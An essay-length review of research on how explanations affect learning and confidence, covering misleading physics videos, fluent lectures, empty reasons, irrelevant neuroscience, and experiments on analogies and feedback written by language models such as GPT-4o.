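Explainer videos are films, usually under ten minutes long, that many students watch on YouTube. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) describes a popular German one that suggests a car "has" a lot of force. Physicists instead define force as something that acts on an object and changes its motion. By June 2021 the video had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes, and one viewer had commented that it was much better than their teacher.

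To test whether viewers can tell the difference, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos of a little over two minutes each, with the same narrator, drawings and examples. In one, the narrator correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that a golf ball stops rolling because of friction. In the other, the narrator said that fast, heavy objects have a high force, and that the ball stops when its stored force runs out. The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary school teachers to watch one of the videos. Most of the trainees had taken no physics in their last three years of school.

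The students took the same nine-question test before and after the video. Each question had two correct answers and two that someone with the misconception would choose. Among those who saw the misleading video, the score for misconceptions rose from 34 to 65 percent, while the score for correct answers barely changed (48 to 50 percent). Among those who saw the correct video, the score for correct answers rose from 45 to 63 percent and the score for misconceptions stayed at about a third.

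Both groups were about equally convinced that their video was correct and that they had understood it. On a scale where 1 was the strongest conviction, the misleading video averaged 1.66 and the correct one 1.71. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to be more convincing because it matches everyday experience, but the difference was negligible.

The students who saw the misleading video felt they had understood it, and in one sense they had, because they learned what it taught, but they mistakenly believed it was true. They may have trusted it more because researchers showed it to them. Still, beginners' ratings did not show which explanation was wrong. Self-explanation might not have helped, because people can fluently explain a false theory to themselves.

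### Setting a task after the video

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer tested whether a task would give viewers a more realistic view of what they had learned. Their students, also trainee primary school teachers, watched a correct seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. In the first experiment, 88 of them then spent up to 30 minutes applying the video's ideas to new cases, such as a car driving uphill, while another 96 only watched the video.

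The task lowered the students' confidence that they had understood from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. Those who only watched the video averaged 3.59. But the task did not improve knowledge. Students who did it got 49 percent of the test questions right, compared with 50 percent for those who didn't.

The students who did the task may have judged themselves more accurately. The correlation between belief and test score was 0.36 for them and 0.21 for the students who didn't do it, but with groups of this size such a difference could easily arise by chance. The fall in belief is also hard to interpret, because only the students who did the task answered the belief questions twice that day, and Meyers and colleagues had found that asking people twice lowers their ratings. Some questions also changed from asking about the video to asking about the task.

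The second experiment compared applying the ideas with restating the video's content. Applying the ideas lowered belief more, from 3.57 to 3.21, while restating lowered it from 3.70 to 3.53. After the session, both task groups scored higher on knowledge, on average, than students who had only watched the video, but those students had started with lower scores and improved by at least as much.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer tested students again about a month later. Only 36 students from the first experiment took part, and the two groups had similar knowledge scores. In the second experiment, the students who had done no task were now the least confident, averaging 2.49 compared with about 3.0 for the others. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer nevertheless conclude that the tasks had a lasting benefit, because confidence and knowledge were correlated among students who had done a task (0.50) but not among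 those who hadn't (0.03). These correlations are based on 31 and 17 students respectively, about half of those who had attended the main session. They also suggest that the students without a task were more self-critical because they had known more at the start, but the reported scores show that these students had known less.

The immediate drop in confidence is therefore the most solid result from these experiments. The drop could be useful if it leads students to keep studying, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

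### Lectures and the feeling of learning

A task can also make people feel that they are learning less when they are learning more. In an experiment reported in 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned introductory physics students at Harvard to a polished lecture or to a class in which students first tried the problems in small groups and then heard the solutions. The content and handouts were the same. The two groups swapped methods for the next topic. After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a test.

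Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active class, yet rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. Struggling with a problem may feel like failing to learn, whereas a smooth lecture rarely shows students what they can't do. Other research strongly supports the gain in scores. A 2014 meta-analysis of 225 studies by Freeman and colleagues found that active teaching in science, engineering and mathematics raised test scores by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. It did not examine how much students felt they had learned, so there is much less evidence for that part of the Harvard result. Students who were more used to active classes might have rated them higher.

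In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues isolated the effect of a lecturer's delivery. Students watched one of two short videos in which the same person explained a scientific concept. In one video she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to recall about half of the content, and those who saw the halting version about a quarter. Both groups recalled roughly a quarter.

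Follow-up studies have replicated this only in part. In 2016 Carpenter's group used a 22-minute lecture and tested students immediately, after ten minutes or after a day. Students again rated the fluent lecturer more highly, and their test scores again did not consistently differ. This time the fluent delivery did not raise their overall confidence in what they had learned. A 2018 study did find higher confidence without better learning. Fluent delivery thus raises ratings of the teacher more reliably than it raises students' confidence in their own knowledge. One possible reason the effect on confidence varies is that a longer lecture gives students more evidence about whether they are following the content. Whole textbook passages similarly seemed to weaken the effect of analogies on confidence.

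### Reasons and explanations with nothing in them

The best-known experiment on empty explanations, which give the reader nothing to learn, took place at a photocopier. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues had experimenters ask 120 people who were about to make copies at a New York university if they could go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some gave a real one (being in a rush), and some gave an empty or "placebic" one (having to make copies). The favour was small when the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large otherwise.

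| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer interpreted this as mindlessness, with people recognising the familiar form of a request with a reason and complying without considering the reason itself. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

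Popular accounts often leave out the second row. Each condition for the small favour also had only 15 or 16 people, so the increase from 60 to 93 percent amounts to five people. In a partial replication that Valerie Folkes published in 1985, people paid attention to the reason even for a small favour. They were less willing to help when the asker could have avoided the problem, for example when the asker just didn't want to wait. The original experiment also measured politeness to a stranger, which may have little to do with how people evaluate an explanation. Research on AI explanations has mainly used it as a model for control conditions in which people receive an empty explanation.

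The evidence on irrelevant neuroscience is closer to the subject and much stronger. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside what they themselves know, while the bad one only restated that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes, a detail that did not help explain it.

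Among 81 adults without training in neuroscience, adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised their average rating from −0.73 to 0.16, or mildly satisfying. It made little difference to the ratings of good explanations. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience were also swayed by the irrelevant material. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

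Other groups have since replicated the basic effect, though it is usually smaller. Bennett and McLaughlin's 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a modest average effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for pictures of brains, and stronger when the same people could compare versions with and without neuroscience. In 2013, Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments to reproduce an earlier finding that a brain image makes an article more convincing, and found almost no effect.

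In 2016 Hopkins and colleagues found the same effect outside neuroscience. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. Readers may assume that describing something's smaller parts explains it more deeply. Cruz and Lombrozo similarly propose that people take unfamiliar technical words to fill a gap in a circular explanation. Most of this research measures satisfaction, so it shows that people overrate some explanations but not that they learn less from them.

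### When confidence keeps pace with knowledge

An explanation can also raise confidence by about as much as it raises knowledge. Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025) tested this in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, using a 1,141-word textbook-style passage on natural selection. A comparison group read an equally long passage about comets. All participants rated their knowledge of natural selection from 1 to 100 before and after reading.

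The first experiment, with 229 people, measured only confidence, which rose by about 13 points among those who read about natural selection and hardly changed among those who read about comets. A warning that the topic was complex and that most non-experts do not understand it well made no difference.

The second experiment added a standard 24-question test that required people to apply the theory to cases such as whales and cacti. Among 452 participants, confidence rose by 11.9 points after the natural selection text and by 1.1 points after the comets text. Readers of the natural selection text also answered about two more questions correctly (8 percentage points), so the extra confidence was roughly in line with the extra knowledge. Withall and colleagues found no significant effect of the text on overconfidence, measured here as the confidence rating minus the percentage of correct answers,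 but their results were consistent with an increase of up to about 8 points.

A third experiment with 450 people gave similar results. Everyone took the test before and after reading, and scores rose by 2.9 questions with the natural selection text and 0.3 with the comets text. The researchers also told half the participants their first score and the average score of other people. Overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 3.8 in this group and stayed at about 18 in the group that received no feedback. The feedback lowered people's confidence but did not improve what they learned. In the second experiment, taking the test beforehand without feedback had reduced overconfidence by raising scores, while confidence stayed the same.

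These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Carpenter and Weisberg changed features that could affect a person's impression without adding anything to learn. Their experiments show that people can feel they have learned more when they haven't, but not how often this happens in ordinary reading. Withall and colleagues instead wrote a plain summary and left out distracting material. They note that texts with other features might affect confidence differently, and cite earlier work in which familiar but irrelevant details made readers more confident about what they had learned.

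The physics videos fit both patterns. Viewers were equally confident after the correct video and the misleading one, but only the correct video improved their knowledge of physics. If confidence depends mostly on how clear and credible an explanation seems, it will match learning when a clear explanation is also accurate and informative, and exceed learning otherwise. The natural selection text was accurate, and the test covered what it taught.

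Measuring how much overconfidence an explanation causes also requires a comparison group that didn't receive it. In the second experiment, people who had read the natural selection text were overconfident by 16.6 points on average. People who had read only about comets were overconfident about natural selection by 13.7 points, so most of the overconfidence did not come from the explanation. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's experiments had no group that skipped the video, so they can't show how much of their students' unwarranted confidence came from watching it.

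## Experiments with analogies written by language models

A textbook author writes one analogy for all readers and usually doesn't explain which parts correspond. A language model can write one for each reader in seconds, base it on something that reader knows well, and explain the correspondence, but it can also get the analogy wrong. Few researchers have tested what people learn from analogies written by language models. The two experiments with detailed scores used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released in 2023 and 2024, and studies of newer models have mostly collected opinions.

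### How often the analogies were wrong

In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took ten concepts from Chinese high-school physics and biology textbooks. They gave GPT-4o the textbook passage on each concept and asked for three analogies. Following structure-mapping theory, they asked for familiar sources that shared relations with the target but did not look like it. Three of the researchers checked the 30 analogies and found no errors in 16. They sorted the errors in the others into four types, and some analogies had more than one.

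| Error type | What goes wrong | Analogies affected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy object paradox | The source breaks physical laws or common sense | 8 |
| Inappropriate analogy | The comparison misrepresents the concept | 7 |
| Object confusion | The same object plays different roles | 7 |
| Logical contradiction | The text contradicts itself | 1 |

One analogy had all of the first three errors. In nuclear fission, a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. GPT-4o compared this to cutting a watermelon in half. The knife was the neutron, and the splashing juice was the energy. Seeds then flew out and cut open other watermelons, which represented the chain reaction. This made the neutron a knife in one sentence and a seed in another. Seeds also can't cut watermelons. Finally, a reader might conclude that a neutron slices through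 a nucleus, when in fact the nucleus absorbs the neutron and becomes unstable.

The researchers added four rules against these errors to the prompt, but this did not help: 16 of the next 30 analogies were correct. They then asked GPT-4o to choose the best of its three analogies for each concept. Six of the ten it chose were correct. Random choice would have produced about five, so GPT-4o showed little ability to recognise its own mistakes.

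All five of the chosen biology analogies were correct. Of the five in physics, three were wrong. A fourth explained wave-particle duality with an imaginary amusement ride that was both a slide and a trampoline. The last described a passing ambulance to explain the Doppler effect, which is an example of the effect and not an analogy for it. (The count of six presumably leaves this one out.)

The researchers interviewed a physics teacher, who blamed the attempt to find a counterpart for every feature of a concept. He said a chain reaction resembles falling dominoes, but the conversion of mass into energy is too abstract to have an everyday equivalent.

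These error rates describe a 2024 model. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one may well avoid obvious mistakes like describing seeds that cut watermelons, so the figure of 16 in 30 is a poor guide to what a chatbot would produce today.

### A test with high-school students

Shao and colleagues tested whether the analogies helped 49 students aged 15 to 17 with four concepts they had not yet studied. Two were from biology (the immune response and the regulation of blood sugar) and two from physics (nuclear fission and fusion, and wave-particle duality). The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. One group received the textbook explanations, and the other received GPT-4o's analogies followed by the same explanations.

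The students had 25 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions, five on each concept, and to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. They kept the explanations in front of them throughout, so the test shows how well they could use the material to find answers, but not what they could do without it. The researchers discarded five papers with too many blanks, which left 22 in each group.

| | Textbook only | Textbook and analogies |
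|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, biology | 40% | 48% |
| Correct answers, physics | 74% | 77% |
| Confidence, biology (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Confidence, physics (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The gain in biology was less than one question in ten. It was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 4 percent of the time if the analogies had no effect. The gain in physics was not significant (*p* = 0.41), and the *p*-value for the gain across all 20 questions was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Confidence rose significantly in both subjects.

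Students' confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy. Shao and colleagues measured the correlation between the two for each group and concept using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. All the values were between −0.2 and 0.2. These estimates are rough because there were only 22 students, who answered five questions at a time.

The researchers conclude that the analogies often made students overconfident, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that confidence rose. They point out that for wave-particle duality, the increase in confidence was statistically significant and the increase in accuracy was not. But accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as in biology, and the sample was too small to establish a gain of that size on five questions, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified.

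The clearest sign of harm came from a correct analogy, in which GPT-4o compared the body to a city and the immune system to its police and security services. On one question about the immune response, the analogy group scored 27 points lower than the textbook group, a difference of six students. Several students in the analogy group seem to have believed that plasma cells recognise antigens, the molecules that mark an invader. According to the textbook, other cells (such as B cells) recognise antigens, and plasma cells release the antibodies that help destroy the invader. The analogy included the release of antibodies but left out how antigens are recognised.

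The textbook explanation on the same sheet of paper included the missing step. But two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group said they read the analogy first, answered the questions, and did not go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. On two other questions about the immune response, the analogy group scored 32 points higher, so the analogy may have helped students with the material it covered while hurting their answers about what it left out. None of these three differences was statistically significant by itself.

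More accurate models won't necessarily prevent this kind of mistake, because every analogy leaves something out and a reader who stops at the analogy won't learn what is missing.

### Biology, or better analogies?

Shao and colleagues interpret their results as showing that generated analogies help more in biology than in physics. The students they interviewed agreed, saying that the physics explanations were short enough to follow directly, while the long biology explanations were easier to approach with an overview. However, both biology analogies in the test were correct, whereas one of the two physics analogies, the watermelon, was not. The difference between subjects could therefore be due to the quality of the analogies.

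The results for individual concepts support that alternative. The table averages the differences that Shao and colleagues report for each question.

| Concept | Subject | Analogy | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune response | Biology | Correct | +8 points |
| Blood sugar | Biology | Correct | +7 points |
| Wave-particle duality | Physics | Correct but fanciful | +8 points |
| Fission and fusion | Physics | Wrong | −2 points |

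Only the wrong analogy failed to produce a gain, which may be because it was wrong or because the fission questions were very easy. On two of the five questions, every student in both groups answered correctly, so no analogy could have improved those scores. The easy questions may also have hidden some harm from the watermelon analogy, though a few students noticed that it was wrong. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving different students good and bad analogies for the same concept.

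Even the biology result could be due to chance. The researchers compared the groups on accuracy and confidence for the whole test, each subject, each concept and each question, more than 50 comparisons in all. At the usual threshold, two or three would be significant by chance. Correcting only for testing two subjects separately would have lowered the threshold to 0.025, which the biology gain would not have met.

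The analogy group also had more to read than the textbook group, as in the experiments by Wiley and colleagues. Students said they valued the biology analogies as overviews, so a short plain summary might have worked as well.

### Analogies that teachers edited

Teachers can correct an analogy before students see it. Shao and colleagues followed a physics teacher and a biology teacher for a week as each taught two classes of 25 students with similar entrance scores. Each teacher used GPT-4o's analogies in one class and taught the other as usual. On the teachers' advice, some prompts now asked for an analogy for just one aspect of a concept.

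The physics teacher used two of the four analogies offered, and the biology teacher used four of nine. They edited half of the analogies they used. The physics teacher changed a jigsaw puzzle to the pixels of a display screen, which he thought students knew better. The biology teacher rejected a high-speed elevator as an analogy for proteins that speed up reactions. Elevators carry things, so students might have confused these proteins with the ones that transport substances, which the teacher was comparing to a conveyor belt.

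GPT-4o compared the reaction that links amino acids into a protein to combining building materials. The biology teacher felt that this left out the key point, that the reaction removes a water molecule at each link. Students instead heard a better analogy, knocking down the walls between classrooms to join them.

Both teachers reported that the class with analogies did better. The physics teacher said it outscored the other class by nearly 20 percent on a ten-question homework assignment, mainly because the other class confused average and instantaneous velocity on the two hardest questions. He had compared average velocity to filming a movement and instantaneous velocity to taking a snapshot. The biology teacher said more students with analogies could summarise the functions of proteins in their own words, but saw no clear difference on simpler topics.

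This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each condition had only one class, so any other difference between the classes could explain the result. The teachers knew which class had the analogies and judged the outcomes themselves, partly from how attentively students nodded. The study also can't show what the model contributed, because teachers who spend extra time choosing and revising analogies might teach better even without a model.

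Six teachers, including the original two, later spent a week using a tool that generated analogies to their specifications. Each teacher produced 15 to 42 analogies and marked 20 to 60 percent of them as useless. They still found the tool helpful because they could easily discard the bad analogies, which a student who doesn't know the subject couldn't do.

### Analogies fitted to one reader

A personalized analogy compares a new idea to something from the reader's interests or experience. This could solve the problem of textbook analogies that rely on things readers don't know, such as the ballast of a submarine. *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 60 adults recruited online. They learned about linear regression, which fits a straight line to data to make predictions, and convolutional neural networks,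 which are often used to recognise images.

Cao and colleagues surveyed participants about their interests and prior knowledge. For half of them, GPT-4 then wrote analogies based on their answers. The other half read standard explanations with generic analogies from a free online course. The experiment therefore compares personalized analogies with generic ones, although the researchers sometimes describe the generic material as plain explanations.

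In a study by Cao and colleagues, scores on a multiple-choice quiz rose by 2.56 points with personalized analogies and 2.64 points without them. Yet people who had read the personalized analogies enjoyed the material more and were more likely to say they had grasped the concepts quickly, could explain them to someone else and could still recall them. Cao and colleagues interpret the answers about recall as evidence of better long-term retention, but they did not test anyone later, and short-term gains do not always last. In a computing course that Bernstein and Sibia describe, a brief analogy from an instructor produced a significant short-term gain on only one topic, and the gain did not persist into later exams.

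Participants also explained the concepts in writing, and two experts who teach AI scored their answers. Personalization had a much larger advantage in these scores than on the quiz.

| Experts' criterion | Generic material, before and after | Personalized analogies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.92 → 1.99 | 1.05 → 2.81 |
| Accuracy | 1.02 → 2.06 | 1.00 → 1.87 |
| Application | 0.24 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 2.04 |

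Written answers may show understanding that a multiple-choice quiz misses, so this result deserves a follow-up. But the advantage in application is more than two standard deviations, which is very large for a short reading exercise, while accuracy was slightly lower. People who had read a personalized analogy already had an application to write about, and the experts may have rewarded them for repeating it. The experts could also have guessed which group an answer came from if it mentioned someone's hobby.

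The statistics also need checking. Cao and colleagues report the same two numbers, 2.64 and 2.56, as both average gains and *t* statistics. A *t* statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, so both pairs are unlikely to match. They also report *p* < 0.0001 for the first result, but a *t* of 2.64 with this many participants would give a *p* of about 0.01. Their analysis of enjoyment appears to cover only 37 of the 60 participants. The quiz provides no evidence that personalization improved learning, and the evidence from the written answers is hard to trust without a replication.

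Ye and Wu (2025), in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, had language models write analogies for "simulated or real student profiles" and then gave the learners multiple-choice questions. They report a "notable improvement in comprehension", but their summary does not separate the results for real and simulated students, and only the results for real students are direct evidence of whether people learn.

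In *Boosting Scientific Concepts Understanding*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues use one language model as a teacher and another as a simulated student to study whether the teacher's analogies help the student understand scientific concepts. Two members of that team also worked on the high-school experiment. Simulated students let researchers test many analogies cheaply, but a model has usually encountered the concept in training, so an analogy may help it recall the concept rather than learn it. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cites several studies in which models could not reliably imitate students through prompting alone, and notes that models have trouble reproducing how people improve with practice.

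### Who can spot a flawed analogy

Newer models still write analogies whose parts don't quite correspond, especially when someone else chooses the source. Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to explain two programming concepts, linked lists and recursion, to ten computing students at the University of Toronto. A linked list is a chain of items in which each item points to the next. A recursive function solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions until it reaches one it can answer directly. For each concept, students thought aloud about a generic technical explanation and an analogy based on one of their interests.

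A student who was a fan of the manga series *One Piece* read an analogy that compared a linked list to a voyage in which each island's compass points to the next island. The student noticed that the route in the story eventually returns to the first island, so it resembles a circular list rather than the kind the analogy was supposed to explain. The student also objected to an analogy between recursion and a badminton rally, because recursion needs a problem that keeps shrinking and a rally can go on indefinitely. The student suggested golf instead, because each stroke tends to cover less distance.

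Another student, who edited videos, criticised an analogy in which each clip kept track of the next one. In editing software, the playhead (the marker that moves along the timeline) does that. These errors are subtler than seeds cutting watermelons, and finding them required knowing both the programming concept and the hobby.

Bernstein and Sibia call this "two-sided analogy auditing". All ten students had already completed a course that covered the concepts, so they could check both sides. A beginner who loves *One Piece* knows that the route is circular but may not know that an ordinary linked list isn't. Readers can inspect the source of a personalized analogy, but they still need to know the target to judge the mapping.

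The study did not measure an error rate. The researchers chose the output that covered the learning goals and read most clearly. They did not select for a sound mapping because they wanted students to have something to criticise. Recursion is also harder to explain through badminton than through the source that suits it best. For example, an analogy based on completing a Sudoku one cell at a time worked fairly well, though one student found a flaw in how it ended. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 makes fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did.

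Most of the students found the personalized analogies more engaging or memorable than the technical explanations. The student who found the flaw in the *One Piece* analogy even expected to think of linked lists that way in future. One student was less critical of an analogy written for them, but another trusted theirs less because the match to their interests seemed forced. A Minecraft player preferred the technical explanation because it was complete without a follow-up question.

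These reactions can't be attributed to personalization alone, because all of the personalized texts and none of the generic ones were analogies. Bernstein and Sibia also describe a study by Hallal and colleagues in which more than 80 percent of chemistry students said that AI-written narratives made concepts clearer, but this result reflects only the students' perceived understanding.

### Analogies that students make themselves

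Students who can get an analogy on demand may also not try to think of one themselves. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 800 responses from a large physics course at an American university. The topic was the Morse potential curve, which shows how the energy of two bonded atoms depends on the distance between them. The atoms repel each other when very close and attract when further apart, and the energy is lowest where these forces balance.

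The students first explained the curve in their own words, then as they would to a second grader, and then in terms of an everyday context of their choice. They then asked an AI system to do the same and listed differences between its answers and theirs. Students seldom used an analogy when explaining the curve to a child, while the AI responses did. But when asked for an everyday context, students came up with a wide variety of analogies. They could evidently make analogies but didn't think to do so, much as many of Gick and Holyoak's participants needed a hint to use the fortress story.

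Sirnoorkar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that students learn more from analogies they make than from ones they are given, perhaps because they have to work out the mapping and notice its limits. Their own study did not test learning, so it can't show whether an AI analogy adds anything to what students learn from making their own. The order of the tasks was still sensible because it gave students something to compare the AI's version with.

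The design also followed a UNESCO guide to using ChatGPT in higher education. The guide advises against using AI when accuracy matters and the user lacks the expertise or resources to check the answer. Someone who asks for an analogy because they don't understand the target concept is often in that position, unless they have a textbook or teacher to consult.

### Rated quality

Other studies measure only how good an analogy seems. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports how people rated answers from six models and from humans to puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Such ratings can show whether models or humans complete word puzzles better, but they don't measure how well the analogies of either explain something.

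The models' answers were less varied than people's. The models produced 203,040 answers, of which only 5,943 were distinct, while people produced 26,265, of which 9,136 were distinct. If explanatory analogies are similarly repetitive, asking a chatbot for a second analogy may not always provide the kind of new perspective that the crowd analogy added to the water flow analogy.

Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, tried to improve analogies by generating them in stages. One model finds a source for the target, matches their parts, and writes the explanation, and then a different model scores the result. To explain an atom, for example, the first model might choose the solar system, match the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets, and explain how they correspond. Barakat and Kochmar compared 12 models on collections of analogies whose parts were already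 matched.

Listing the target's parts helped the system pick a source from a fixed set, raising the average success rate of the search from 56 to 67 percent in one collection. The list helped little when models had to come up with a source themselves, as a chatbot normally does. Giving models the parts also improved their written explanations, but Barakat and Kochmar measured this by how closely the text resembled a reference explanation. A text that scores well on this measure could still confuse a beginner, and one that explains the concept differently could teach it well despite a low score.

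In the final stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each analogy from 1 to 3 on coherence, the soundness of the mapping, and explanatory power. Seven graduate students in AI and business rated 45 analogies in the same way and ranked the three candidates for each concept by how useful they would be for learning. The model agreed with people's rankings more reliably than with their exact scores, so it could be useful for choosing among candidates. GPT-4o had done little better than chance at that task in the high-school study. However, this study compared the model's ratings with people's opinions, not with the error checks that Shao and colleagues used.

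To score explanatory power, the raters had to guess whether an analogy would help a learner, because no learner took a test. Raters can give high scores for qualities that don't help. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), AI-written explanations that a model judge had rated highly gave people no advantage over learning by themselves.

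## Laboratory experiments on learning from AI explanations

Researchers have used larger samples to test what people learn from language models' explanations that contain no analogy, which are the majority. In a typical experiment, people practise or read with a model's help and then take a test without it. Some experiments found that AI explanations raised scores, and others found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the comparison group received, which could be nothing, the correct answer or a text to reread.

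### Explanations compared with the correct answer

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, ran two large experiments on high-school mathematics. In the first, about 1,200 people practised problems like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. One group saw only the correct answers. A second also saw GPT-4's explanations. A third saw explanations that GPT-4 wrote when told to act as a tutor and suggest memorable strategies. Within each group, some people had to try a problem before seeing the help, and the others saw the help first. Everyone then answered similar new questions without help.

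People who saw explanations did better on the test than people who saw only answers. The benefit was largest for those who tried the problems first, but explanations also helped people who saw them before trying. EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a summary on an education company's blog, reports that among people who received explanations, accuracy was more than 10 percent higher for those who tried first. The tutoring instructions may also have helped slightly.

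The two kinds of explanation could differ a lot. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4's default explanation was a correct but obscure formula, while the tutoring version suggested making up a convenient value for an unknown number. Suppose a driver goes somewhere at 30 miles per hour and returns at 60. To find the average speed, a learner could memorise the formula 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two speeds, or pretend that the distance each way is 60 miles. The trip out then takes two hours and the return takes one, so the driver covers 120 miles in three hours, an average of 40 miles per hour.

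According to EdTech Evolved, about half the people who saw an explanation used its strategy on the test (51 percent for the default version and 47 percent for the tutoring version). Of those who saw only answers, 72 percent guessed or used another method, so at most 28 percent came up with one of GPT-4's strategies themselves. This suggests that people who saw explanations scored higher because they had picked up a method. The explanations also made people feel that they had learned more and that the test was easier, and some of that extra confidence was justified because they had in fact learned more.

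The experiment tested learning over a very short period. People practised two problems, played a game for a minute, and took a two-question multiple-choice test. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* also points out that no group received an ordinary textbook explanation. The result therefore shows that an explanation can teach more than an answer, but not whether GPT-4's explanations were better than a textbook's.

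A more recent experiment with newer models found much less benefit. For *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. They practised three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gap for a gate, and the correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

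After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation and a diagram. A third saw everything the second group saw and, after a mistake, two or three sentences about that mistake, which Gemini 3.5 Flash generated on the spot. A fourth group discussed the problem with an AI tutor. The test included harder versions of the practice problems.

Neither type of explanation reliably improved test scores compared with the correct equation alone, and the personalized explanations did not reliably beat the general ones. The main statistical test counted the tutored group among those who had received an explanation, which should have made a benefit easier to find. Without that group, the advantage of written explanations on the harder practice problems was about 0.1 standard deviations, based on a rough calculation from the reported effects. The uncertainty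 range includes both no benefit and a benefit of about a third of a standard deviation.

By the same calculation, people who received written explanations still rated their feedback about a third of a standard deviation more helpful than people who saw only the equation did.

Asher and colleagues were surprised by the result, because a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues found that detailed feedback usually works better than the correct answer alone. They suggest that beginners may be unable to understand a detailed explanation. The two experiments also differed in how much the correct answer revealed about the method. An answer of 40 miles per hour reveals almost nothing about how to find an average speed, but the equation 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500 reveals nearly the whole solution. A learner who wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500 can compare the two equations and see which parts are missing.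 If this explains the different results, explanations should help most when the answer doesn't reveal the method. Researchers could test this by giving the same learners both kinds of problem.

### When the explanation is wrong

In the second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who read them learned less than those who read correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer. A likely reason is that an explanation with an arithmetic error can still show the right method, such as multiplying speed by time. The misleading physics video that Kulgemeyer and Wittwer tested was more harmful because its error was in the central idea.

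In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues compared wrong explanations with no help. They gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback, and the other three received AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time, or always wrong. The always-correct and always-wrong groups both improved more than the group without feedback.

The researchers suggest that people noticed the constant errors and thought harder as a result. Consistent with this, the group whose feedback was always wrong spent more time on the problems and was more confused than the group with no feedback. But the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not do significantly better than the no-feedback group, although it should also have benefited if noticing errors helps people learn. People may check less carefully when much of the feedback is right, but chance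 is at least as likely an explanation, since each group had only about 63 people.

The test also repeated the questions that people had answered at the start, so it provides little evidence about transfer. Learners with less prior knowledge were worse at recognising wrong feedback, so it is risky to assume that beginners will generally catch an AI's mistakes, even if these learners benefited from the exercise. The evidence on perceived usefulness is unclear, because the researchers report in one part of their summary that the group with constant errors found the feedback most useful, and in another that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

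### AI help compared with other ways of studying

Outside an experiment, someone who doesn't ask a chatbot can usually reread the chapter, search the web or ask a friend. An AI explanation is worth using if people learn more from it than from those alternatives in the same time.

In a University of Maryland thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) compared AI study guides with rereading. Participants read passages about the natural and social sciences, then reread them, reviewed a study guide written by ChatGPT, or reviewed a version of the guide with blanks to fill in. They enjoyed both kinds of guide more than rereading, but neither kind improved their overall test scores.

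People who used the guide with blanks did better on the test questions that matched the blanks, and they judged their own understanding more accurately. They were less overconfident than the other groups and better at telling which passages they had understood. When they couldn't fill in a blank, they had a reason to lower their estimate that people who only read the guide didn't have. The improvement in judgement therefore came from the exercise, which a teacher could have made without a model.

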